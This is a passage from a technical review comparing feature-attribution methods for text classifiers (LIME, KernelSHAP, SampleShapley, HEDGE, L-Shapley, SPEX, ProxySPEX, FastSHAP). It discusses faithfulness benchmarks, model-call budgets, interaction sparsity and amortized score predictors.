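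Nine crowd workers saw the top-scored word or phrase from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed what the LSTM had predicted. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time for HEDGE, 85% for LIME, 82% for leave-one-out, 78% for SampleShapley and 56% for KernelSHAP. With only 100 reviews, HEDGE's lead over LIME could easily be due to chance. HEDGE could also show phrases of up to five words, which may have been easier to guess from than single words. Like agreement with human highlights, a correct guess is weak evidence of faithfulness.

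### Does LIME fail on BERT?

LIME was close to SampleShapley on the LSTM and the CNN, but on BERT its AOPC fell to 0.134 on SST and 0.060 on IMDB. Chen and colleagues concluded that LIME is not fully capable of interpreting BERT. If the same were true for other modern classifiers, it would be a good reason to avoid LIME for them. The 2016 tests by Ribeiro and colleagues don't show whether it is, because the classifiers with known important words were much simpler than BERT.

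Other studies do not reproduce the collapse. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked the top-scored tokens in steps of 10% and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. Lower is better, because performance should fall quickly if the method found the important words. These are the averages over five BERT models trained with different seeds:

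| Method | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48.14 | 42.17 | 59.04 |
| SampleShapley | 56.05 | 52.99 | 65.84 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 52.23 | 69.00 |
| Random scores | 56.05 | 56.45 | 49.26 |

On BERT, LIME beat SampleShapley and leave-one-out on all three datasets, but it had no such lead on the CNN or the LSTM. The HEDGE benchmark showed the opposite pattern, with LIME doing relatively worse on BERT.

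The evidence is noisy, though. LIME's results had standard deviations of 8 to 14 points across the five models. SampleShapley's result and standard deviation on sentence pairs both match those for random scores to two decimals, which looks like a copying error. On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens, all three methods did worse than random scores. The methods also used different amounts of computation. Atanasova and colleagues counted about 74 times as many arithmetic operations for SampleShapley as for LIME on sentence pairs, but less than half as many on tweets.

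Hase and colleagues provide stronger evidence that LIME does not fail in general. They ran LIME with 996 calls on BERT and short SST texts, and compared it with an exhaustive search for the words whose removal lowers the predicted probability most. Removing the words LIME chose lowered the probability by an average of 52.4 percentage points, compared with 56.3 for the best possible sets. Pham and colleagues' retraining tests, described in the previous section, also showed that LIME found informative words for BERT.

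Interactions between words, which a linear surrogate cannot represent, don't seem to explain LIME's poor result in the HEDGE benchmark. Leave-one-out and SampleShapley also give one score per word, and both reached about 0.46 on SST with BERT. LIME's default kernel gives word scores somewhere between theirs, so with enough samples it should have done about as well.

Sampling error could have scrambled the ranking only if there were very few samples. By the rough formula given earlier, a surrogate that is typically off by 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.012 per word after 5,000 samples. The standard error reaches 0.12, which is large enough to hide most words' effects, only when the number of samples drops to around 50.

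HEDGE ranked first for faithfulness even though it scores each word with every other word replaced by padding. So broken text doesn't convincingly explain LIME's lower rank either, although LIME's masked texts are often missing half their words or more.

The remaining explanation is a fault in the set-up. One possible fault is the label mix-up suspected in the test by Mihaila and colleagues, which would make LIME pick the wrong words for about half of the reviews and lose roughly half of its AOPC. But LIME's scores were only 29% and 17% of SampleShapley's, so that mistake alone would not explain the whole gap. A mismatch between LIME's words and the word pieces that BERT reads seems the most likely cause, because it could scramble the ranking almost completely and would not affect a network that reads whole words. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check. Either way, the 0.134 is weak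 evidence against LIME.

### LIME against direct search at 1,000 calls

Hase and colleagues aimed to control the amount of computation when they compared LIME, Anchors, Integrated Gradients and several search methods. They used six datasets, with 500 texts and ten BERT models for each. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the other words change.

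The two measures were comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the chosen tokens, and sufficiency, which is the drop after keeping only those tokens. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both measures were averaged over explanations of four sizes, from 5% to 50% of the tokens.

Each method could use 1,000 passes through the model, including those for measuring the result. LIME used 996 for its samples and four for the measurements. Each step of Integrated Gradients takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes gradients, so it could run only 498 steps.

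The winner was Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random set of tokens of the required size and measure its comprehensiveness or sufficiency.
2. Swap one chosen token for one outside the set, skipping any set already tested.
3. Keep the new set if it scores better, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat until the calls run out. Ten such searches run side by side, with 100 calls each.

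Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which picks sets of words at random and keeps the best. LIME was the best of the methods that score each word, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons in the main table, which covers five datasets and two ways of training BERT.

The search methods have an advantage in this comparison because they directly optimize the quantity that the test measures, and LIME does not. They also return a set of words instead of a score for each word, and the best set of two words may not be part of the best set of four. Hase and colleagues argue that if the best set under a measure is a bad explanation, the problem is the measure, not the search. That is reasonable, but the test still cannot show that search gives better explanations by any other standard.

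The budget was also less equal than it looks. The search methods got 1,000 calls for each of the four explanation sizes, while LIME's one set of scores served all four. Hase and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 250 calls per size. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for ordinary BERT models:

| Dataset | Average words | LIME, 1,000 calls for all sizes | Local search, 250 calls per size | Local search, 1,000 calls per size |
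|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| SNLI | 24 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 279 | 33.9 | 25.8 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 315 | 39.8 | 28.4 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 47.6 | 41.9 | 56.3 |

With the same total number of model calls, local search was more faithful on the three datasets with short texts, and LIME was more faithful on the three with long ones. This makes sense because a swap tests a change to one set, while each LIME sample adds information about every word. With 25 swaps per search, local search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets in a 300-word text. At 1,000 calls, a study using only SST and a study using only MultiRC would have reached opposite conclusions about which method is better.

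### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues were mainly concerned that ordinary models aren't trained on masked text, so their outputs on it partly reflect chance. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. The training examples never include a lone mask token, so the model's output for one depends on things like its random starting weights. Yet every explanation that masks the word would compare the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token.

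To fix this, they add a masked copy of each text to the training data, keeping the label and removing 50% to 95% of the tokens at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

The explanations then scored worse on many of the tests. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 for LIME and from 72.8 to 47.8 for local search. Hase and colleagues attribute the higher scores on ordinary models to unfamiliar text, which makes it easier to find sets of words that push such a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. If they are right, much of the faithfulness measured on ordinary models reflects how those models react to unfamiliar text. Local search was still the best method overall on the retrained models.

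This remedy is worth considering for anyone who trains their own classifier and expects to explain it. It doesn't help people who need to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different model.

### Tests on decision models in 2026

Two studies from November 2026 use typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. One model call gives a usable output, as with a classifier.

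Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gave LIME and KernelSHAP 512 masked texts each and compared them with leave-one-out. The test deleted words from 60 sentence pairs and 40 invented notes about emergency patients. LIME and KernelSHAP found words that mattered more to the prediction than those leave-one-out found. LIME and KernelSHAP barely differed, though LIME was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness.

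One of the notes shows why leave-one-out did worse. It describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the model gives a 0.987 probability that he needs immediate care. Either symptom is enough for the model to predict this, so deleting any single word changes the probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out's top five words include "glasses" and "arrived", while LIME's top three are "droop", "slurred" and "sudden".

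The linear surrogate fitted poorly in some of these tests, explaining a median of only 3% of the variation in the outputs for yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs. Yet on the smallest Qwen-based model, LIME and KernelSHAP both reached a comprehensiveness of about 0.57 on such questions. When the surrogate fits poorly, the sizes of the scores may be unreliable, but their ranking can still be useful. This is another reason to doubt that interactions alone caused LIME's collapse on BERT.

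Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, compared LIME and KernelSHAP at only 32 calls each. They scored whole sentences and table rows instead of words, on 3,279 questions about documents, and checked whether the top-scored unit was one that people had marked as evidence. LIME beat KernelSHAP on all eight models, by 12 to 21 percentage points. Leave-one-out, with a median of 36 units to remove, did about as well as LIME. These are the results for the largest Gemma-based decision model, in percent:

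| Dataset | Median units per document | LIME | KernelSHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 9 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 |
| MultiRC | 14 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 77.8 |
| FinQA | 30 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 90.2 |
| HotpotQA | 48 | 78.4 | 49.8 | 82.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 51 | 78.0 | 56.0 | 69.3 |
| ContractNLI | 64 | 86.4 | 64.6 | 84.5 |
| ConditionalQA | 64 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 78.2 |

KernelSHAP was slightly ahead of LIME on SciFact, where 32 calls are more than three times the number of units. It fell far behind on documents with more units than calls, where the regression has too few equations to determine the scores. LIME has the same shortage, but its penalty on large scores probably keeps its fit stable. Delaunay's 512 masks far outnumbered the words in each input, which may be why KernelSHAP kept up with LIME there.

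Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with people, not faithfulness, and they say that evidence for the right answer can differ from what influenced the model. In Delaunay's results, leave-one-out was the least faithful of three methods, but it agreed best with the expected answer on one small model. In the patient notes, 55% of its top words were in the sentences that described the planted symptoms, compared with 50% for LIME and 48% for KernelSHAP.

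Overall, these tests favour LIME over KernelSHAP with few model calls and show little difference between the two with many. The tests didn't include SampleShapley or HEDGE, so the 2020 benchmark remains the main direct comparison of those two methods with LIME.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

A fair comparison should count every run of the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a study of tabular data, uses 5,000 samples for LIME and 1,500 coalitions for KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP averages each coalition over 40 background rows, so it runs the model 60,000 times, 12 times as often as LIME. Unlike many studies, this one states that the two methods' compute is not matched.

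Since leave-one-out cannot use more than n + 1 calls, comparing methods at a single budget will always be unfair to some of them. Plotting faithfulness against the number of calls for each method would be better. Running time is also worth reporting, since it can differ between methods that make the same number of calls. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, explaining 500 texts with 1,000 calls per text took 2.5 hours with LIME and five hours with local search.

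All the methods should also remove words in the same way, because otherwise the comparison partly measures the damage done by each way of removing them. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, lost. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with a mask token or switched off the model's attention to them. On film reviews, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option did, and replacing tokens' numerical representations with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more.

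Averaging over words generated by BERT was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, but the comparison is unfair to generated words. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random masks per text for the other four options, and used only one mask for generated words because of the computation required. A single mask is more likely to remove something crucial.

The choice of measure can determine the result in advance, as it did for local search. Delaunay found a milder case of this with two versions of KernelSHAP, one that explains the probability and one that explains its log-odds. On all six decision models, each version scored higher on the measure that matched it, although the differences were small and not statistically significant. A comparison should therefore use at least one measure that none of the methods optimizes, and include random scores as a baseline.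 Such a baseline was needed to show that LIME, SampleShapley and leave-one-out all failed on Atanasova and colleagues' long reviews.

Exact Shapley values are a more direct check on methods that estimate them. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes them for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, even when a text is too long to test every subset. On four text datasets, the largest error was typically 10% to 43% of the text's largest score for KernelSHAP, and 16% to 84% for SamplingSHAP, a version of SampleShapley. The study left out IMDB because long reviews would have needed far more than 1,000 samples each. This doesn't show that KernelSHAP is more accurate for the same number of calls, because a sample can take a different number of calls in each method.

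Finally, a comparison has to fix or report text length, because length affects how much a method can do with a given number of calls. With 1,000 calls, SampleShapley can sample about 47 orderings of the words in a 20-word text, but only about five for a 200-word text. Most of the tests that favour one method by a wide margin use either short sentences or long documents, and readers should check which before applying the result to their own texts.

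## Can regularities in the model's behaviour reduce the number of calls?

Shapley values are averages, so random sampling can estimate them for any classifier. Predicting the output for untested texts is harder, because an arbitrary classifier could return 0.5 for every coalition except one that nobody has tried. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as exponentially hard without further assumptions.

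Any method that needs far fewer calls than random sampling has to assume something about the classifier. The assumptions in use are that words interact mostly with their neighbours, that only a few interactions are large, and that large interactions contain smaller ones.

### Locality: L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, assume that distant words hardly affect each other's contributions. HEDGE's neighbour rule rests on a similar idea. L-Shapley scores a word by its exact Shapley value within a window that contains the word and up to k words on each side. Everything outside the window is absent. The score is

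φ(i) = (1/w) × Σ [ 1 / C(w − 1, |T| − 1) ] × [ v(T) − v(T without i) ]

where w is the number of words in the window, and the sum runs over every subset T of the window that contains word i.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so scoring all n words takes about 4^k × n calls. For 20 words, that is 80 calls when k is 1, 320 when k is 2 and 20,480 when k is 5.

With k set to 1, L-Shapley gives the exact Shapley values for "not bad film". But in "not a bad film", the window around "not" doesn't include "bad". If the classifier ignores "a", "not" scores −0.1 and "bad" scores −0.4, although the whole text raises the probability of POSITIVE by 0.3. Setting k to 2 restores the correct scores.

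C-Shapley saves more calls by considering only unbroken runs of words. "Not" should contribute about as much to "not heartwarming" as to "It not heartwarming", which is missing a word and rarely occurs in real text. A run of s words that includes word i gets the weight

2 / [ s × (s + 1) × (s + 2) ]

C-Shapley weights each run of words containing word i by the share of word orders in which word i arrives after the rest of the run but before the two words bordering the run. It takes about (k + 1)² × n model calls, or 720 for 20 words when k is 5. The published weights are too small for runs that touch the start or end of the text, because such a run has at most one bordering word. For "not bad film", the published weights give "not" a score of about 0.05, while the corrected weights give 0.3.

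Chen and colleagues prove that the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε if the word is nearly independent of the words outside its window. Here ε is an upper limit on how much information the word and the outside words carry about each other, whether or not the label and any of the other words in the window are known. For C-Shapley, the bound is 6ε, and the word must also be nearly independent of all words that do not touch its run.

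Reviews are unlikely to meet this condition. A review with "wonderful" in the first sentence is more likely than average to have "superb" in the last, so each word helps predict the other even when they are far apart. The theorem also defines v using the probabilities of the absent words, while the experiments replaced those words with padding. The theorem explains when locality is a good assumption, but it doesn't guarantee accurate scores in practice.

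The experiments gave L-Shapley, C-Shapley, LIME, KernelSHAP and SampleShapley the same budget of four calls per word. This makes them one of the few tests of the last three methods on text at equal cost. Chen and colleagues replaced the top-scored words with padding in 1,000 texts per dataset and measured the fall in the predicted label's log-odds:

| Dataset and model | Average words | Average calls | Result |
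|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, word-based CNN | 326 | 1,302 | L-Shapley best, with LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly behind |
| News articles, character-based CNN | 43 | 173 | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the rest |
| Yahoo questions and answers, LSTM | 108 | 434 | C-Shapley best by a wide margin, then LIME |

With four calls per word, SampleShapley can sample only about four word orders, so it is not surprising that it never performed best. Under the same limit, L-Shapley could use only k = 1, and it did poorly on the LSTM, which Chen and colleagues suspect relies on longer phrases. A version of C-Shapley that fits a regression to the outputs covered all runs of up to four words.

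The IMDB result is partly due to the classifier. Its convolutional layer reads three words at a time, the same number as L-Shapley's window, so the classifier is largely local by design. None of the three models was a transformer.

### Sparsity: writing the value function as a sum of interactions

Distance doesn't matter if one assumes instead that only a few interactions are large, wherever their words stand. To make this precise, one can rewrite the value function with the Boolean Fourier transform:

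v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of the words, and F(T) is a fixed number for each subset. F(T) is added if S keeps an even number of the words in T and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. There are as many terms as coalitions, so the rewriting alone doesn't reduce the number of model calls, but it helps when most of the terms are close to zero.

"Not bad film" has eight terms, and only three are not zero:

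| Subset T | F(T) |
|---|---|
| no words | 0.45 |
| not | −0.15 |
| not, bad | 0.20 |
| the other five | 0 |

For the text "bad", the first two terms keep their signs and the third changes sign, which gives the correct value, 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.1. The term for "not" and "bad" together is 0.2, a quarter of their interaction of 0.8.

Once the terms are known, attribution scores follow without more calls. The Shapley value of word i is

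φ(i) = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|

where the sum covers only subsets that contain word i and have an odd number of words. For "not" this is −2 × (−0.15) = 0.3. The pair term drops out, as do all terms with an even number of words. Pairing each mask with its complement helps KernelSHAP for the same reason. An even-sized term has the same sign in both texts of the pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their outputs.

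The difficulty is finding the large terms. A text of 100 words has about 79 million subsets of up to five words, far too many to list in a regression. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find them without a list:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. Combining two masks means keeping the words that exactly one of them keeps.
2. Run the model on the 256 texts and compute the Fourier transform of the outputs. This sorts all the terms of v into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one of them.
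3. Flip a chosen set of words in all 256 masks, so that kept words become absent and absent words return, and run the model again. A term changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its words.
4. Repeat this for about 40 chosen sets. If a group has one large term, the sequence of sign changes shows which words belong to it.
5. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave a single large term in other groups, and continue until nothing new turns up.

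SPEX does this with three groupings. It takes the flipped sets from an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate a few wrong signs. In its basic form, the code works when the number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore tolerate three wrong signs for a two-word interaction, but none for a five-word interaction.

With these settings, a text of 93 to 215 words takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls. Butler and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for 100 features and interactions of up to five. At the 65 calls a second measured earlier for BERT, 20,000 to 31,488 calls take five to eight minutes per text. The number of calls grows slowly with text length, reaching 43,008 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. SPEX is wasteful for very short texts, because it takes 21,504 calls for a text of 12 to 36 words, and a 14-word text has only 16,384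 coalitions.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the terms predict a DistilBERT classifier's output on 10,000 random masks per film review. The table gives R², the share of the variation explained:

| Words in review | SPEX | Regression on all pairs | LIME | KernelSHAP | Terms SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 150 |
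| 128–255 | 0.82 | not run | 0.63 | −3.94 | 114 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | not run | 0.61 | −4.78 | 86 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | not run | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |

SPEX explains more than LIME at every length, so interactions matter to this classifier. But for reviews of 32 to 63 words, an ordinary regression with a term for every pair does nearly as well as SPEX. On a question-answering dataset with inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, the regression did slightly better (0.59 against 0.57). SPEX's more elaborate search is mainly worthwhile for longer texts.

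The last column shows fewer terms than words for the longest reviews, but this is weaker evidence for sparsity than it looks, because SPEX finds only terms that stand out in their group. The terms it finds leave 29% of the variation in those reviews unexplained, and hundreds of small terms could account for that. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the function isn't sparse, and that it may need too many calls when each one takes a lot of computation.

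### Hierarchy: ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX adds the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with large terms for some of its subsets. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have a joint effect, there should also be a term for "never" and "fails". A search can then start from single words and extend them, which is how a decision tree grows. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model on a × n × log₂(n) random masks, where a is between 2 and 8 in the experiments.
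2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Compute the Fourier terms of the trees exactly and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Re-estimate those terms with a regression on the same outputs, if this improves the predictions for held-out masks.

For "not bad film", one tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad" is enough. Without "not", the output is 0.5 without "bad" and 0.1 with it, so the average is 0.3 and half the difference (without minus with) is 0.2. With "not", the outputs are 0.4 and 0.8, so the average is 0.6 and half the difference is −0.2. Averaging 0.3 and 0.6 gives the constant, 0.45, and half their difference gives the term for "not", −0.15. Averaging 0.2 and −0.2 gives the term for "bad", 0, and half their difference gives the term for the pair, 0.2.

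This tree finds the pair because "not" has an effect of its own. The word "bad" has no average effect over all coalitions, so a tree would not split on it first. After the split on "not", the effect of "bad" is clear in both branches.

Butler and colleagues tested for hierarchy on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They ran SPEX until it explained over 90% of the variation and took the largest terms. For each term, they calculated what share of the subsets formed by removing one word were also among the largest terms. The average was consistently above 80%. For "not bad film" it is 83%, because only one of the two words in the pair "not bad", the word "not", is itself among the largest terms.

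That measure can be high even when there is no hierarchy among the interactions. Single words count as perfect matches as long as the constant is a large term, so a constant, 80 single words and 19 unrelated pairs would score 81%. A more convincing measure is the percentage of terms that one can build up one word at a time from other large terms, which was close to 100% for both tasks.

The Fourier transform itself creates a hierarchy, which also makes the finding less surprising. If the output rises by 0.8 only when "not" and "bad" are both present, this effect alone gives terms of size 0.2 for the pair, each of the two words and the constant. Any effect that requires several words together produces a term for every subset of them. Language has many such effects, so the assumption is plausible beyond the 40 inputs tested.

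Boosted trees can miss effects that depend on words matching. Suppose a classifier of grammatical sentences returns 0.5 when a text has both brackets of a pair or neither, and 0.1 when it has only one. The pair has a term of 0.2, but neither bracket has a term of its own, so a first split on either one does not improve the fit. Boosted trees also did poorly in a simulation by Butler and colleagues with ten random five-feature interactions and no terms for smaller sets of features.

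The table compares the number of calls, including SampleShapley for reference:

| Method | 20 words | 256 words |
|---|---|---|
| L-Shapley, k = 1 | 80 | 1,024 |
| L-Shapley, k = 2 | 320 | 4,096 |
| ProxySPEX, a = 2 | 173 | 4,096 |
| ProxySPEX, a = 8 | 692 | 16,384 |
| SPEX, settings above | 21,504 | 35,328 |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, walks | 2,100 | 25,700 |

The n × log₂(n) rule is a guess guided by theory. Results on recovering sparse signals suggest that the number of samples should grow with the number of large terms and with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues assume the number of large terms is proportional to n, and say that the theory doesn't directly apply.

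ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to explain the outputs equally well on film reviews and captioned images. It was only about three times as fast on reviews and five times as fast on images. With up to 8 × n × log₂(n) masks, SPEX was at best about as good as a Lasso regression without interactions.

Lasso soon stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Like LIME's surrogate, Lasso has no interaction terms, and extra masks cannot make up for that. If doubling the number of calls no longer improves a linear surrogate's predictions, further calls only make its scores more stable, and a surrogate with interactions is worth trying.

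### Do Shapley values predict masked outputs badly?

Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of their comparison because it was much less faithful than Lasso in the SPEX experiments, with an R² below zero. A negative R² means that predicting the average output for every mask would have been more accurate. Taken at face value, this result would be a serious objection to every method that estimates Shapley values.

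Two explanations can show a reader the same word scores and still differ in R², as "Not bad film" illustrates. KernelSHAP's word scores are the Shapley values 0.3, 0 and 0, and the best linear fit to all eight outputs has the same scores. Only the constant differs, because KernelSHAP has to start from the empty text's output of 0.5, while the best fit starts from 0.3. Over the eight masks, R² is 0.36 for the best fit and −0.28 for KernelSHAP.

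Long texts make this worse. A uniformly random mask of a 256-word text keeps about 128 words, give or take 16, so the test hardly ever includes a nearly full or nearly empty text. But Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text. Suppose those outputs are 0.9 and 0.5, and the outputs for half-masked texts are all close to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The Shapley values predict about 0.7 for a typical half-masked text. That error of 0.1 alone lowers R² to about −10, even if the scores rank every word correctly.

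Kang and colleagues call SHAP's result unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the model's output, not to predict its outputs on masked inputs. The Banzhaf value, by contrast, gives all coalitions equal weight when averaging a word's marginal contributions, and the test likewise draws all masks with equal probability. R² on uniform masks is a reasonable way to compare SPEX, ProxySPEX and Lasso, which all try to predict outputs on masked inputs, but a low R² is a poor reason to reject Shapley values.

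ProxySPEX also learns from texts that lack about half their words, which is a weakness because its purpose is to explain the full text. Butler and colleagues checked this indirectly by removing from the full text the words that each method ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's words changed the output more than removing Lasso's, so what ProxySPEX learned does carry over to the full text to some extent.

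### Tree proxies for Shapley values and interactions

Two methods from 2026 keep the boosted trees but choose masks better suited to estimating Shapley values. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) sample masks from the Shapley kernel, fit the trees and compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. They do not cut the result down to a few hundred terms, which they argue can lose accuracy when large groups of features interact.

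Their objection is sound in principle, but in its tests ProxySPEX lost almost nothing by keeping 200 terms. SurrogateSHAP's scores are exact for the trees, so any error in the trees passes into the scores uncorrected. Lu and colleagues used SurrogateSHAP to divide credit among the people whose pictures trained an image generator, and did not test it on words.

ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, estimates interactions as well as single scores. It samples coalitions of every size equally often and computes the trees' Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly. ProxySPEX instead computes them from the trees' Fourier terms, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of these. Computing the interactions directly was usually faster, by a factor of between two and more than 10,000, but it doesn't reduce the number of model calls.

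ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors by the method that Tree MSR uses for single words, but the correction is often too noisy to help with interactions. For a text of n words and m calls, its variance grows in proportion to n/m for pairs and n²/m for groups of three. On a 200-word text, the correction for groups of three would need far more than 40,000 calls. Thies and colleagues advise using it for fewer than 30 features, or when m is far larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of k features. In their medium-sized problems, that meant more than 10,000 calls.

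Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an interaction version of KernelSHAP, often by orders of magnitude. Only one dataset consisted of text alone, with 14-word IMDB excerpts and a DistilBERT classifier. Running the classifier on all 16,384 coalitions of 14 words takes about four minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how well ProxySHAP works on longer reviews, where a proxy would be needed. The datasets with over a thousand features don't provide better evidence for text models, because the models explained there were themselves tree ensembles, as in the larger tests of Tree MSR.

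The tree settings also matter. With many features or few calls, 2,000 trees of depth three did better than the default of 100 trees of depth six. Shallow trees can represent only interactions among a few features, so using them assumes that the model relies mostly on such interactions.

### When a model has many large interactions

Sparsity may depend on how the model was trained. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) cites earlier work that typically found 50 to 150 interactions per input. It then tracks how interactions change during a language model's fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task.

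Early in fine-tuning, often within the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions among large groups of words. About half of these had raised the score of the correct answer and the other half had lowered it, so they largely cancelled out. Most of the lost interactions did not appear in other language models, and Zhang and colleagues regard them as noise. With longer fine-tuning, similar interactions gradually reappeared.

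This could matter a good deal for SPEX and ProxySPEX. Effects that cancel in the full text may not cancel in a masked one, because masking breaks up some groups of words and leaves others complete. In the Fourier transform, a single effect that needs ten words to be present spreads over 1,024 small terms. Explaining an overtrained classifier may therefore take more calls than explaining a well-trained one, or leave more of the output unexplained. Nobody has measured this directly. Zhang and colleagues did not test SPEX or ProxySPEX, and they extracted interactions among only a sample of the words in each prompt, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of words.

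Users can check these assumptions on their own text by running the model on a few hundred extra masks, leaving them out of the fit, and comparing the fit's predictions with the model's outputs. At 65 calls a second, 200 masks take about three seconds. Half of the masks should remove only a few words, since uniformly random masks would not test texts close to the full one.

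## When is it cheaper to train a model that predicts the scores?

Every method so far computes its scores from scratch for each new text, although a word like "wonderful" probably gets a high score in most reviews that contain it. Amortization uses such regularities. One computes careful explanations for a few thousand texts, trains a second network (the predictor) on them to produce the scores, and then explains each new text with one run of the predictor. Whether this saves computation depends on how many texts one explains afterwards.

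### Learning from precomputed scores

The simplest design is ordinary regression. Yang and colleagues scored 25,000 Yelp reviews using SampleShapley with 25 word orders. They took the same kind of scores for 9,815 MNLI sentence pairs from Thermostat, a public collection of explanations. Their predictor is a BERT model with one extra layer that turns each token's representation into a score. They trained on 80% of each set, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and precomputed scores.

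The predictor takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.47 seconds on Yelp for KernelSHAP with 200 samples. The table gives the rank correlation with the 25-order scores:

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| A second 25-order run | 0.84 | 0.75 |

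Noise in the reference scores, shown in the last row, explains little of the predictor's error. Correcting for it with the square-root rule used earlier for KernelSHAP raises the predictor's correlations only to about 0.67 and 0.48.

The weaker MNLI result is more likely to come from the task itself than from the limited data that Yang and colleagues link it to. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance on Yelp, and MNLI had more than 7,800 training pairs. The word "delicious" matters in most restaurant reviews, but how much a word in a sentence pair matters depends on the other sentence.

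The correlation may also overstate the predictor's quality. When Yang and colleagues masked the top-scored 1% to 20% of tokens, the tokens chosen by the predictor were more influential than those chosen by KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less influential than those chosen by KernelSHAP with 2,000. Unlike the correlation, which covers the whole ranking, this test depends on the top of it.

The reported squared error on Yelp is 0.0000045 for the predictor and 0.0066 between two runs of the reference method. A predictor can't match a noisy reference much more closely than the noise allows, so the two numbers are probably on different scales and comparing them isn't useful.

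A trained predictor gives the same scores every time, but those scores still depend partly on randomness in training. The scores from two predictors trained on the same Yelp data with different seeds had a correlation of 0.76. When each predictor was trained on a different random 30% of the data, the correlation was 0.65.

Yang and colleagues also tested the Yelp predictor on film-review sentences from SST-2, with the same Yelp-trained classifier. The correlation was about 0.50 at 0.017 seconds per text, while KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46 in 1.6 seconds. This is a fairly easy transfer because both datasets are about sentiment. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on explanations in a new domain without checking them.

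### Learning without precomputed scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, skip the precomputed scores. They train the predictor on the regression that KernelSHAP solves separately for each input:

1. Pick a training input and a random mask drawn from the Shapley kernel.
2. Have the predictor score the features, and shift all the scores equally so that they satisfy the efficiency axiom.
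3. Run the explained model on the masked input and compute the squared error for that mask, as in KernelSHAP's regression.
4. Adjust the predictor to reduce this error, and repeat.

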